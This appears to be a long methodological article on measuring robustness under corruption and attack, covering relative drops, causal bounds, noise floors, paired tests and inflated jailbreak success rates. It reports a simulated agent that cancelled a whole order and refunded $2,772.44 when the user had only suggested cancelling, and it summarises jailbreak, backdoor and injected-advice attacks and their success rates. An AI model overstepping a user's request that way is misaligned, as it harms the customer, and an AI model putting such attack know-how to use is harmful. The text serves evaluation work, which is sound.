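Subtracting clean error can reverse an apparent improvement. Between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mean corruption error fell from 100% to 76.7%. But mean relative corruption error rose from 100% to 105%, so corruption reduced ResNet-50's accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. For example, suppose AlexNet gets 80% of corrupted images wrong and ResNet-50 gets 62% wrong. The corruption error is 62/80, or 78%, while the relative corruption error is (62 − 23.9)/(80 − 43.5), or 104%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better overall accuracy explained most of the improvement on corrupted images. Some other designs improved on both measures, including ResNeXt-50, which had a mean corruption error of 68.2%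 and a mean relative corruption error of 88.6%.

Despite its name, relative corruption error compares absolute drops in accuracy and doesn't divide them by the classifier's own clean accuracy. A classifier that gets every image wrong, clean or corrupted, therefore scores a perfect 0%.

*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to models that handle both images and text, where corruption might damage perception, reasoning or both. It finds that a model's size alone does not determine its robustness.

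### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares a classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a new set of images with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on the new images, but Taori, Dave and colleagues would call the first more robust. Ranking classifiers only by their scores on the new images confuses robustness with general accuracy. Measuring the drop from the clean score helps, but doesn't show how large a drop to expect from a classifier of a given accuracy.

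They estimated this from a collection of 204 classifiers. For the 78 that had ordinary training, accuracy on the standard test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of that test set with new photographs. The fitted trend gives an expected score, β, for each level of clean accuracy, and effective robustness is the actual score minus the expected one:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − β(clean accuracy).

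If classifiers with 80% clean accuracy typically scored 68% on the new images, and those with 90% typically scored 79%, then the first classifier in the example would have an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −3 points.

A change to a classifier can raise its effective robustness but lower its accuracy on the new images, if clean accuracy falls far enough. Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is accuracy on the new images with the change minus accuracy without it. On one set of video frames, classifiers trained against adversarial perturbations averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, meaning they did better than their clean accuracy predicted. But those based on ResNet-50 averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness, so on average they got more frames wrong than ResNet-50 without that training.

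The predicted trend is less reliable when the test images were chosen to defeat a particular model. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Classifiers with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and above that level scores rise steeply with clean accuracy, so a single trend no longer fits. An evaluator who uses effective robustness for attack tests has the same problem if the attacks were found by searching against one of the models being compared.

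In language models, accuracy and stability are also closely linked, at least without an attacker. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that varied the wording, examples, settings or random noise. A question counted as robust if the model gave equivalent answers to all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On film reviews, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and robust on 81% to 94% of items. If errors had fallen at random across versions, they would have been robust on only 33% to 54%.

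Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness, since it improves along with accuracy. But their data include exceptions, such as two OpenAI models that scored within a point of each other on a reading test, where gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of questions and gpt-oss-20b on 56%. They also acknowledge in their limitations section that the study leaves out strong adversarial attacks. Hu and colleagues' results are a reason not to extend the conclusion to such attacks. Open-Jev-9B was the most consistent model on a separate test using harmlessly rewritten questions, yet attacks overturned 45.5% of its correct decisions.

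### When a small drop is no achievement

*On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions* (2025) treats no change in accuracy as a sign of high robustness. By this standard, a model that answers every question wrongly would count as highly robust, because its accuracy is already zero and cannot fall.

Relative drop can also make weak systems look robust. Of the twelve decision models that Hu and colleagues tested, jevhome-E had the smallest relative drop, 25.6%, but also the lowest clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell from 48.5% to 36.1% under attack. StartLux 4B-Instant had a larger relative drop, 38.3%, but its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 55.8%, which is still higher than jevhome-E's clean accuracy.

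A defence can shrink the drop in accuracy under attack by lowering accuracy on clean inputs. Morris and colleagues trained a film-review classifier to resist an attack that swaps in synonyms, then tested it against one that introduces typing errors. The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 59.0%, and the specially trained one's fell from 61.9% to 52.6%. The training roughly halved the drop, from 18.3 percentage points to 9.3, but the trained classifier was less accurate both with and without the typing errors. The training did help against the synonym attack, raising accuracy from 2.2% to 29.6%.

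On multiple-choice tests, a system can score well above zero by guessing. If the three hypothetical systems were answering questions with four options, guessing would score 25%. C has the smallest absolute drop, but it would lose 12 of its 15 points above that level, or 80%. A would lose 30 of its 65 points, or 46%, and B 15 of its 35, or 43%. Subtracting the guessing score suits attacks that confuse a system, but an attack that steers it towards a wrong option can push accuracy below 25%.

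### Conditioning on first-time successes

Wu and colleagues report a second version of the relative drop that uses only the tasks an agent solved without the bad advice. This removes the baseline failures, but it tests each system on a different set of tasks. System A would face the attack on 90 tasks and system C on 40, and C's 40 are probably easier on average.

Counting only the questions that each model first answered correctly can also change how the models rank. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, Claude Opus 4.8 had a relative drop of 8.7% over all questions, the second smallest of five models. On those questions it had first answered correctly, its drop was 24.9%, the second largest. Part of that increase may be ordinary variation between runs.

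Evaluators can compare two systems on the tasks that both solved without an attack. Hu and colleagues did this for two versions of a small model, one with an extra stage of training. On the 4,380 edits eligible for both, attacks overturned 45.7% of correct decisions in each version. A shared set ensures that both systems are tested on the same tasks, but it shrinks quickly when one system is weak, and it leaves out the tasks that only the stronger system can solve.

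Measures that use only inputs the model first got right can mislead when there are few such inputs. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracks how a classifier's behaviour changes step by step during an attack, using only images the classifier got right before the attack. Its models had clean accuracies between 84% and 92%. According to the paper, when clean accuracy is very poor and few such images remain, the curves can look smooth and stable even though the classifier is failing.

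### Rescued cases that disappear

Wu and colleagues' results also include a case where the attacked score is higher than the clean one. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 61.5% of 200 tasks normally and 63.0% with misleading advice, a relative gain of 2.4%. However, it failed 6.5% of the tasks it had solved normally when given the advice.

The agent solved 123 tasks without the advice and 126 with it. With the advice, it failed 8 of the original 123, so it must have solved 11 others that it had failed before. The two scores differ because the overall score includes both the losses and the gains, while the solved-only score includes only the losses. Wu and colleagues suggest that the advice prompted the agent to explore more, though ordinary variation between runs could also produce gains and losses of this size.

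When a system gives several answers at once, a measure can also be one-sided if it counts lost correct answers but ignores added wrong ones. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) tests models that attach labels such as publication type to medical papers. Its attack success rate is the share of correct labels that disappear after the text changes. If a change makes the model add three wrong labels but keep all the correct ones, the attack success rate is zero. The study also reports the F1 score, which penalises wrong labels, on both the original and changed texts.

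### Equal counts with unequal harm

Every rate above weights all failures equally, even if some do far more damage than others. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulated customer-service conversations, a user wanted to change the colour of some T-shirts and then suggested cancelling the order. The agent cancelled the whole order and refunded $2,772.44. In another, the agent tried several fixes for a customer's picture messaging and then transferred the customer to a human. Both count as failed tasks, although the second did little damage.

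Partial credit partly reflects how serious an error is. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Wu and colleagues report the average share of required facts that an agent's answer covers, so an answer that misses one fact in ten loses less credit than one that misses all ten. But the score treats every fact as equally important, so a missing payment deadline lowers it as much as a missing page number. An evaluator who knows which errors are most serious can separately report how often they occur in clean and attacked runs.

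### Reporting both rates

A combined score can hide the direction of a change as well as its size. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) applies the relative drop to generated text, using a score for overlap with a reference answer. It then adds this drop to two measures of how much the output changed, with weights of 0.1 for the drop, 0.8 for change in meaning and 0.1 for change in wording. The formula uses the absolute value of the drop, so a 20% improvement adds as much "risk" as a 20% decline. The weights are a judgement too, and the paper notes that other combinations are possible. (Deciding what counts as success for generated text is a separate problem, which the section on summaries takes up.)

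The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using several complementary measures because no single one is enough. At a minimum, evaluators should report clean accuracy and accuracy under attack alongside any combined score, including scores designed for agents, such as net resilient performance. They should measure both rates on the same tasks and state the number of tasks. Readers can then calculate the absolute or relative drop. A relative drop alone isn't enough to recover the two rates, because a 25% drop could be a fall from 60% to 45% or from 20% to 15%.

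Evaluators who have paired results should also publish the numbers of harmed and rescued cases, which readers can't recover from the two rates.

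## How many failures the attack caused

The clean and attacked failure rates, p0 and p1, put bounds on how many cases an attack harmed but don't determine the exact number. Every document has two of what statisticians call potential outcomes: whether the summary would omit the decisive fact without the attack, and whether it would omit it with the attack. For now, suppose that both are fixed, so that running the same document again under the same conditions always gives the same result.

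In most fields, nobody can observe the same individual's outcome both with and without a treatment. A patient, for example, either takes a drug or doesn't. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) describes an online experiment in which half of users click, whether they see the old version of a page or the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking. Both explanations produce the same click rates, so a larger experiment couldn't distinguish them, and an average effect of zero doesn't show that a change is harmless.

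### Limits on the number of harmed cases

Let h be the share of cases that the attack harms and r the share that it rescues. Cases that fail either way cancel in the subtraction, so p1 − p0 = h − r, which gives h = (p1 − p0) + r. Because r can't be negative, the harmed share is at least the excess failure rate, or zero if the attack lowered the failure rate. Harmed cases all fail under attack, so h can't exceed p1. They also all pass in the clean run, so h can't exceed 1 − p0. Together:

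max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ h ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

For the invented summariser, these are the limits of 4 and 34 harmed documents given earlier. At the lower limit, the attack added four failures and changed nothing else. At the upper limit, it prevented all 30 failures that occur without it and caused 34 others, which is hard to believe but consistent with the rates. Tian and Pearl (2000) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that no narrower limits follow from the two rates alone.

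### Would this failure have happened anyway?

An investigator usually starts with a failed run and wants to know whether it would have passed without the attack. The share of attacked failures that would have passed is h divided by p1. Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, calls this the probability of necessity. Dividing the limits above by p1 gives

max(0, p1 − p0) / p1 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0) / p1.

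Of the summariser's 34 failures under attack, between 4 and 34 needed the attack, which is anything from 12% to 100%.

When the attack raises the failure rate, the lower limit equals 1 − p0/p1, so it exceeds 50% if the rate more than doubles. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling as a test of legal responsibility. They consider the test conservative because the true probability may be higher than the lower limit. To meet the test, the summariser would have to fail more than 60% of the time under attack.

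The limits are close together when clean failures are rare and the attack nearly always works. In the backdoor test with sentence structure as the trigger, the failure rate was 3.76% without the backdoor and 99.19% with it, so between 96% and 97% of the attacker's successes needed the backdoor. For GPT-4o in AgentDojo, the failure rate was 31% without the attack and 49.9% with it, so the attack caused between 38% and 100% of the failures that occurred under attack.

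Pearl pairs necessity with sufficiency, the chance that the cause would produce the effect in a case where both were absent. For an attack with fixed outcomes, sufficiency is conditional attack success, and its lower limit is the relative drop. Necessity and sufficiency can differ widely. A shot fired from 1,000 metres rarely kills anyone, but if it does, the shooter caused the death. Likewise, an attack that causes a failure on only one document in a hundred can be wholly responsible for that failure.

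### When the lower limit is exact

If the attack never rescues a case, r is zero and the harmed share equals p1 − p0. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". Under this assumption, the summariser's probability of necessity would be exactly 12%.

The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who can see the result and leave a failing input alone. It is less safe when the attack changes every input. For example, an inserted sentence that disputes the payment deadline may draw the summariser's attention to the deadline. The software-repair agent solved 11 tasks with misleading advice that it had failed without the advice. If an attack turns some failures into successes, the excess failure rate understates the number of harmed cases.

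Kallus shows that sorting cases into groups can narrow the limits without this assumption. Suppose that 40 of the 100 documents are scans and 60 are typed. The summariser omits the fact from 24 scans and 6 typed documents without the attack, and from 26 scans and 8 typed documents with it. The attack can have harmed at most 16 scans, because the other 24 already failed without it, and at most 8 typed documents, because only 8 failed with it. The maximum therefore falls from 34 to 24. Grouping can also raise the minimum. If the failures with the attack were instead 20 scans and 14 typed documents, the totals would still be 30 and 34, but the attack must have harmed at least 8 typed documents, because failures in that group rose from 6 to 14. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such limits in a similar way, using partial knowledge of how the causes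 are connected.

### Comparing attacked cases with different clean ones

The limits hold only if the clean and attacked rates come from comparable cases. They often don't in a log of real incidents, because attackers choose their targets. For example, the 25 contracts with long appendices fail 75% of the time without an attack and 78% of the time with one. Nobody attacks the other 75 contracts, which fail 15% of the time. An analyst who compared the two groups would calculate (78 − 15)/78 and wrongly conclude that at least 81% of the failures in attacked contracts would not have happened without the attack.

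Tian and Pearl give a correction that combines the log with an experiment. Suppose a separate test shows that all 100 contracts together fail 30% of the time without attacks. Since 75 of them fail 15% of the time, the other 25 must fail 75% of the time, even if nobody has tested those 25 without attacks. The attack therefore caused at least (78 − 75)/78, or 4%, of the failures among the 25. Only a quarter of the 25 would pass without attacks, so the attack caused at most 25/78, or 32%, of the failures. The analyst's estimate of 81% is outside this range.

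### Failures the attack affected but did not add

An attack can also contribute to a failure that would have happened without it. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and 18 would have developed it by then without the exposure. The radiation may have caused six cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, and so contributed to all 24. A perfect comparison group would show six extra cases either way.

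An agent that would have run out of time at the end of a task may fail much earlier because it obeyed an injected instruction. The attack caused that failure but didn't increase the total number of failures. The probability of necessity excludes such runs, so it doesn't measure the share of failures in which the attacker was involved. Identifying these runs requires examining what happened during each run, which the section on replay covers.

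### Two clean runs also disagree

An evaluator can run the same document with and without the attack. If the summariser always gave the same result for the same input, the paired table would show that the attack caused exactly 10 of the 34 failures in the attacked runs, or 29%.

But if a summariser's output varies between runs, each document has a probability of failing in each condition rather than a fixed outcome. Suppose that the attack does nothing, that 52 documents always pass, that 16 always fail, and that the other 32 fail half the time. Two runs over all 100 documents would disagree on 16 on average, with eight appearing harmed and eight rescued. The invented table also has 16 disagreements, split ten and six.

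Evaluators can address this by running each document several times with and without the attack. Comparing the clean runs with one another gives a noise floor, which is how much the results change when the evaluator changes nothing. If seven documents typically go from pass to fail between two clean runs, ten harmed cases are weak evidence that the attack had an effect.

Three runs per document are often too few to classify it. A document that fails 20% of the time has a 51% chance of passing three times in a row, and could then look harmed if it fails in the next run. Majority rules also miss some real harm. Hu and colleagues' rule of two wrong answers out of three protects well against chance, but if a document always passes without the attack and fails 20% of the time with it, the rule would count it as harmed only about 10% of the time.

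Even unlimited repeats don't always give the exact share of failures that the attack caused. Suppose a document fails 40% of the time without the attack and 60% of the time with it. The limits now apply to that single document, and between 33% and 100% of its failures under attack would not have happened without the attack. Kallus proves that the share is exact only if each group of cases has a constant outcome in at least one condition. Here a group can be one document, so if a document never fails without the attack, the attack caused all of its failures under attack.

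Giving both runs the same sequence of random numbers can remove some of the variation, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found when restoring recorded runs. This may not be possible with a hosted model.

### Measured noise floors

Hu and colleagues measured a floor of 0.17%, or 4 wrong answers in 2,388 clean calls, with a 95% interval from 0.07% to 0.43%. However, the questions were unusually stable. The model had to answer each one correctly twice before these calls, and for 586 of the benchmark's 862 questions, the reference answer was the one the model had given consistently over ten runs. The low floor supports their results on the questions they used, but other tasks can be much less stable.

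Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models twice on 294 questions with identical settings. The temperature was zero, which tells a model to choose its most likely next word instead of sampling. Even so, 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) changed between runs. Accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points because 115 results went from right to wrong and 106 went from wrong to right. If the second run had included an attack that did nothing, an evaluator who counted each change from right to wrong as harm would have attributed 115 failures to the attack.

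The changes were spread unevenly. Gemini 3.7 Flash had none, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32 in 294, or 11%. Coding questions accounted for 73 of the changes and maths questions for one. Lee mainly uses a stricter score, which counts an answer as correct only if it is right in both runs. The stricter score can only lower a model's result and favours consistent models. Lee also warns that a floor based on two runs is uncertain.

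Coding agents seem to vary even more. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development, compared two setups that differed only after an agent's first attempt had failed, so the first attempts should have had the same results. With one model, the first-attempt result differed between the setups on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), and with another, on 104 of 820 (12.7%). These agents also ran at temperature zero.

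An evaluator therefore can't use a floor measured on another system or another kind of task. But measuring one is expensive. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that running every condition three times would have cost about $7,500. The study instead ran its baselines three times and most of its modified agents once, on the assumption that the modifications didn't change how much results vary. That assumption is riskier in an attack test, because an attack that makes the system pass only about half the time on tasks it used to pass reliably also makes the attacked runs vary more than the clean ones.

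Some of the variation comes from the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) ran a model-based judge three times over the same recorded agent runs, and success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points for two agents. Rerunning both agents from the start gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that judges changed their verdicts on identical material at rates ranging from 0.13% (Claude Haiku) to 5–10% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Repeating the agent's run but scoring each run only once would miss the variation that comes from the judge.

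Repeating identical inputs also misses the variation caused by harmless changes to the input. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 tool-calling tasks ten times each. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of tasks gave different results across the ten runs. They then made small edits to the requests, such as removing extra spaces or adding a generic instruction to use the tools. Gemini's accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%, but the reported spread implies that two versions of the same request gave different results about 3% to 4% of the time.

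Chen and colleagues describe the effect of rewording as 11 to 58 times that of rerunning. This exaggerates the gap because it compares the spread of individual results with the spread of averages over 150 tasks. Their evidence still supports running the inert-text control more than once, with different harmless text each time, because any edit might have changed the results for some of the documents an attack appears to harm.

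### Testing the difference between 30% and 34%

McNemar's test checks whether paired results differ by more than chance would explain, using only the cases whose outcome changed. If the attack has no effect on the failure rate, a changed case is as likely to be harmed as rescued, so the split between the two should follow the odds of fair coin flips. The exact version of the test adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the one observed. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version when fewer than 25 cases change and an approximation when more do.

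For 10 harmed and 6 rescued documents, the earlier coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of about 0.45, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 16 changes, the split would have to be at least 13 to 3 for the p-value to fall below that threshold. No paired table with totals of 30 and 34 could have passed, because even the most favourable one, with four harmed documents and none rescued, has a p-value of 0.125.

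The paired results are consistent with anything from a 4-point fall in the failure rate to a 12-point rise, so the test was too small to show whether the attack raised the rate. A high p-value here doesn't mean the attack is harmless.

The smallest effect a paired test can reliably detect depends on both the number of cases and how many of them change result. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authorisation, has 45 scenarios per condition. It can reliably detect a difference of 18.5 points if 10 scenarios change result, but the difference must be 42.4 points if all 45 do. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question answering, treats a 3.0-point gain as more informative than a 3.5-point gain because fewer answers changed in the 3.0-point comparison. Random variation in a summariser therefore makes a real attack's effect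 harder to detect, even if it doesn't change either failure rate.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for the number of cases needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 0.05 threshold, it is

cases needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / (p1 − p0)².

If the clean and attacked runs use separate documents, the variance is p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1). For rates of 30% and 34%, this is 0.21 + 0.2244 = 0.4344, and the formula gives about 2,130 runs in each condition. If both runs use the same documents, the variance is the share of documents whose outcome changes minus the squared difference between the rates. For the invented table, this is 0.16 − 0.0016 = 0.1584, and the formula gives about 780 documents, each run once clean and once attacked.

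Pairing thus cuts the required sample size by a factor of 2.7. Across 40 comparisons of language models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of applying a generic adjustment for pairing to the result of an ordinary sample-size calculator. With several popular tools, this shortcut gives about half the number of cases needed. In one example, separating 60% from 65% requires 1,028 cases, but the shortcut gives 515.

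These calculations treat documents as independent. A hundred contracts written from five templates carry less information than a hundred unrelated ones, since a weakness in one template affects 20 results. Kotawala compared each of the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with the next in rank. Four of the nine gaps were too small to resolve when the analysis treated the questions as independent. Grouping the questions by subject raised that number to six.

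### When two causes act together

So far, the attack has been the only cause tested. In a pipeline, it may do most of its damage through a weakness that already causes failures. The four failure rates from the bypass comparison can show whether it does. Statisticians call this design a factorial test, and the section on summaries describes a real one that tests combinations of summarisers and agents. The failure rates below are invented.

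| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Lossy stage bypassed** | 0% | 5% |
| **Lossy stage in use** | 30% | 60% |

If the two effects simply added up, the pipeline would fail 35% of the time with both causes present. It fails 60% of the time. The other 25 points are the interaction:

60 − 30 − 5 + 0 = 25.

These failures appear only when both causes are present, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. For example, the summariser might usually keep a warning about a changed bank account but drop it when the attacker adds text calling the warning out of date. A payment stage that read the whole document would still have the warning.

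The 25-point figure depends slightly on what counts as "no interaction". If each cause produced failures independently, some runs would fail for both reasons and the expected rate would be 1 − 0.70 × 0.95, or 33.5%, which leaves 26.5 points to explain. The figure is also uncertain because it combines the random error of several rates. With 100 separate runs in each condition, its 95% interval would run from about 11 to 39 points.

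Subtraction assigns the whole interaction to whichever cause the evaluator adds last. If the lossy stage is already in use, adding the attack raises the failure rate from 30% to 60%, so the attack appears responsible for 30 percentage points. If the evaluator adds the lossy stage last instead, the rate rises from 5% to 60%, so subtraction assigns 55 points to the lossy stage and only 5 to the attack.

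The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result, averages what each factor adds over the possible orders. The attack adds 5 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, an average of 17.5. The lossy stage adds 30 and 55 in the same positions, an average of 42.5.

| How the 60 points are divided | Attack | Lossy stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack added last | 30 | 30 |
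| Lossy stage added last | 5 | 55 |
| Shapley division | 17.5 | 42.5 |

With two causes, this splits the interaction equally, 12.5 points each. The shares always add up to the total and don't depend on the order, which is convenient when a report needs one number per cause. But the equal split is a convention, and no measurement shows that half of the interaction is due to the attacker. Each additional cause also doubles the number of conditions to test, so five causes need 32.

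The probability of necessity instead counts each joint failure towards both causes. When both causes are present, at least 50% of the failures (30/60) would not have happened without the attack, and at least 92% (55/60) would not have happened without the lossy stage. The shares add up to more than 100% because many failures required both causes. An investigator can therefore hold the attacker responsible for a failure without ruling out the summariser as a cause.

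Treating every necessary condition as a cause can also count too many things as causes. In Pearl's example, a fire needed oxygen as well as whatever started it, but nobody would explain the fire by pointing to the oxygen. A lossy stage that fails 30% of the time by itself is harder to dismiss as a background condition than oxygen is.

Someone deciding what to repair needs to know how far each repair would lower the failure rate. If every task is attacked, a perfect filter against the attack lowers the rate from 60% to 30%, while a perfect repair of the lossy stage lowers it from 60% to 5%. These reductions of 30 and 55 points can't be added together, because either repair removes the interaction. Once the lossy stage is fixed, the filter lowers the rate by only another 5 points. If an outside supplier runs that stage and won't change it, the filter gives the full 30-point reduction, so the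 Shapley figure of 17.5 points doesn't match the filter's effect in either situation.

How often attacks occur also matters. If one task in 100 is attacked, the pipeline's overall failure rate is 30.3%. The filter would lower that rate by 0.3 percentage points, and repairing the lossy stage would lower it by 30.25 points.

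## How repeated attempts and scoring errors inflate jailbreak rates

The calculations so far assume that each run gets one try and that the judge scores it correctly. Many tests of jailbreaks, which are attacks meant to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, meet neither condition. A tester can raise a jailbreak's published success rate without improving the attack by allowing more tries and counting a success if any of them works, or by using a judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones.

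### How tries add up

Suppose that a request succeeds with probability p on each try and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the effect of repeated attempts with a request that succeeds 1% of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 60% over 90 tries and 98% over 400.

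The formula applies to one request at a time, so using it on an average across requests can mislead. Suppose 100 requests succeed 2% of the time on average. If each has a 2% chance, about 64 will succeed at least once in 50 tries. If two always succeed and the rest never do, only two will succeed in 50 tries. Real requests fall in between. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the DeepInception attack on Vicuna-7B, it succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each and 66% with five. If every request had been equally easy, five responses would have given about 85%.

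Sampling settings can also raise the best-of-many rate without raising the average. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses per request from Llama 2 13B at each of many settings. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the highest temperatures, where the model's word choices are most random. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

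Chouldechova and colleagues reassess a published comparison of two attacks on the same model. The paper that introduced the Generation Exploitation attack reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for an older attack, GCG. For the higher figure, the model generated 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The GCG figure came from a single response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would give GCG credit if any of 392 prompts from its own search succeeded. Without such a test, readers can't tell from the reported rates which attack is better.

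Changing how many responses each attack may collect can reverse their ranking. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test on Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, twice as often as DeepInception, but it could collect up to 25 responses per request while DeepInception got only one. In a second test, where both could collect five, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. The second test also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

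Running several versions of one attack also adds tries. In *SoK*, a systematisation of research on prompt security, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested an attack that uses a second model as an assistant. Depending on which of four assistants it used, the attack succeeded on 27% to 61% of requests to Qwen3-8B. Counting a request as a success if any of the four versions worked would have raised the rate to 88%.

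### Asking the same question again

The simplest control for extra tries is to send the plain request just as many times. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, in which each method had about 50 tries per request. They sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B to each unmodified request, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the comparison had a reported success rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%.

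The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap between 83% and 88% means little. The 83% may also be unusually high because Chouldechova and colleagues set the temperature to 2.0, twice the highest value in the Generation Exploitation study, and because many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, as discussed below.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 plainly harmful requests and a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. Llama 2 7B had complied with none of them on the first try. After 100 tries at each, their model-based judge marked at least one response as a success for 50% of the requests. One researcher read the responses informally and estimated the figure at about 42%.

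A clean rate of zero on one try is therefore compatible with a high rate over many tries. If all 50 requests were equally easy, a 0.7% success rate per try would be enough to reach 50% after 100 tries. At that rate, a tester who tried each request once would see no successes about 70% of the time.

The baseline should therefore get the same number of attempts per request as the attack. Suppose a new attack on this model had 100 tries per request and succeeded on 60% of requests. It would appear to add 60 percentage points compared with one plain try, but only 10 compared with 100 plain tries.

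Both resampling tests used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and newer models refuse plain requests more reliably. Hong and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to several hosted models, once each at temperature zero. GPT-5.2 complied with none, Claude Sonnet 4 with 1% and Gemini 3 Flash with 3%. These models are no longer the latest either, and the test doesn't show what would happen if each request were randomly sampled 100 times.

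Some attacks succeed far more often than a few retries of a plain request would. CodeChameleon, for example, succeeded on 68% of the requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A plain request with a 1% chance of success per try would need more than 110 tries to have a 68% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Attackers can retry too

A high rate after many tries can still reflect a real danger, since a model that refuses at first may offer little protection against someone who keeps asking for a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that safety assessments report how the chance of at least one confirmed failure grows with the number of tries. Developers need that curve to estimate the risk from a persistent user. But the curve doesn't show that a jailbreak method works unless the method does better than plain requests with the same number of tries.

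Retrying also creates difficulties for attackers that most benchmarks leave out. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges, excludes commercial models partly because submitting harmful requests often led to account suspensions. An attacker also has to recognise the one useful answer among 100. This is easy for a defamatory letter, but much harder for technical instructions that the attacker doesn't know how to check.

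### Successes that do not repeat

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) apply a much stricter rule than "at least one success". They count a jailbreak prompt as successful only if a judge finds it harmful every time in repeated evaluations. They tested four attacks on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 setups they compared. For the PAIR attack, it fell from 96% to 80%.

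The fall disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, and they attribute it to randomness in the judge. The experiment therefore mostly measures changes in the judge's verdicts, rather than models giving harmful answers only some of the time. These changes are the judge's contribution to the noise floor described earlier.

Requiring ten unanimous verdicts can also make the rate too low. If a judge recognises a harmful answer 98% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only 82% of the time (0.98^10). Some jailbreaks that failed the strict rule may therefore have been real. The rates are also rough because at least one comparison used only 10 prompts, so a single changed verdict moved the rate by 10 percentage points.

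Setting the judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts more repeatable, but a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

### What counts as a harmful answer

Judges also disagree because they apply different definitions of success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, or adversarial testing. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judging model.

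Wan and colleagues distinguish between judging whether a model did what the request asked and judging whether its output could cause harm. In their experiments, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two automated judges flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. In their own labels, the researchers counted steps towards making a weapon as harmful even if the steps wouldn't work, but counted fake news as harmful only if it was plausible enough to do harm.

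The definition of success can change whether an attack appears to work almost always or almost never. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack based on translation into languages with little training data, using 50 requests on each of three models. A judge that counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success recorded 144 successes out of 150. A second judge, Qwen3-30B, scored how specific and convincing each answer was, with zero for a refusal, and recorded only four successes. The researchers also read one response from Vicuna to each of the 50 requests and found that 31 simply translated the request back into English, which was neither a refusal nor any help.

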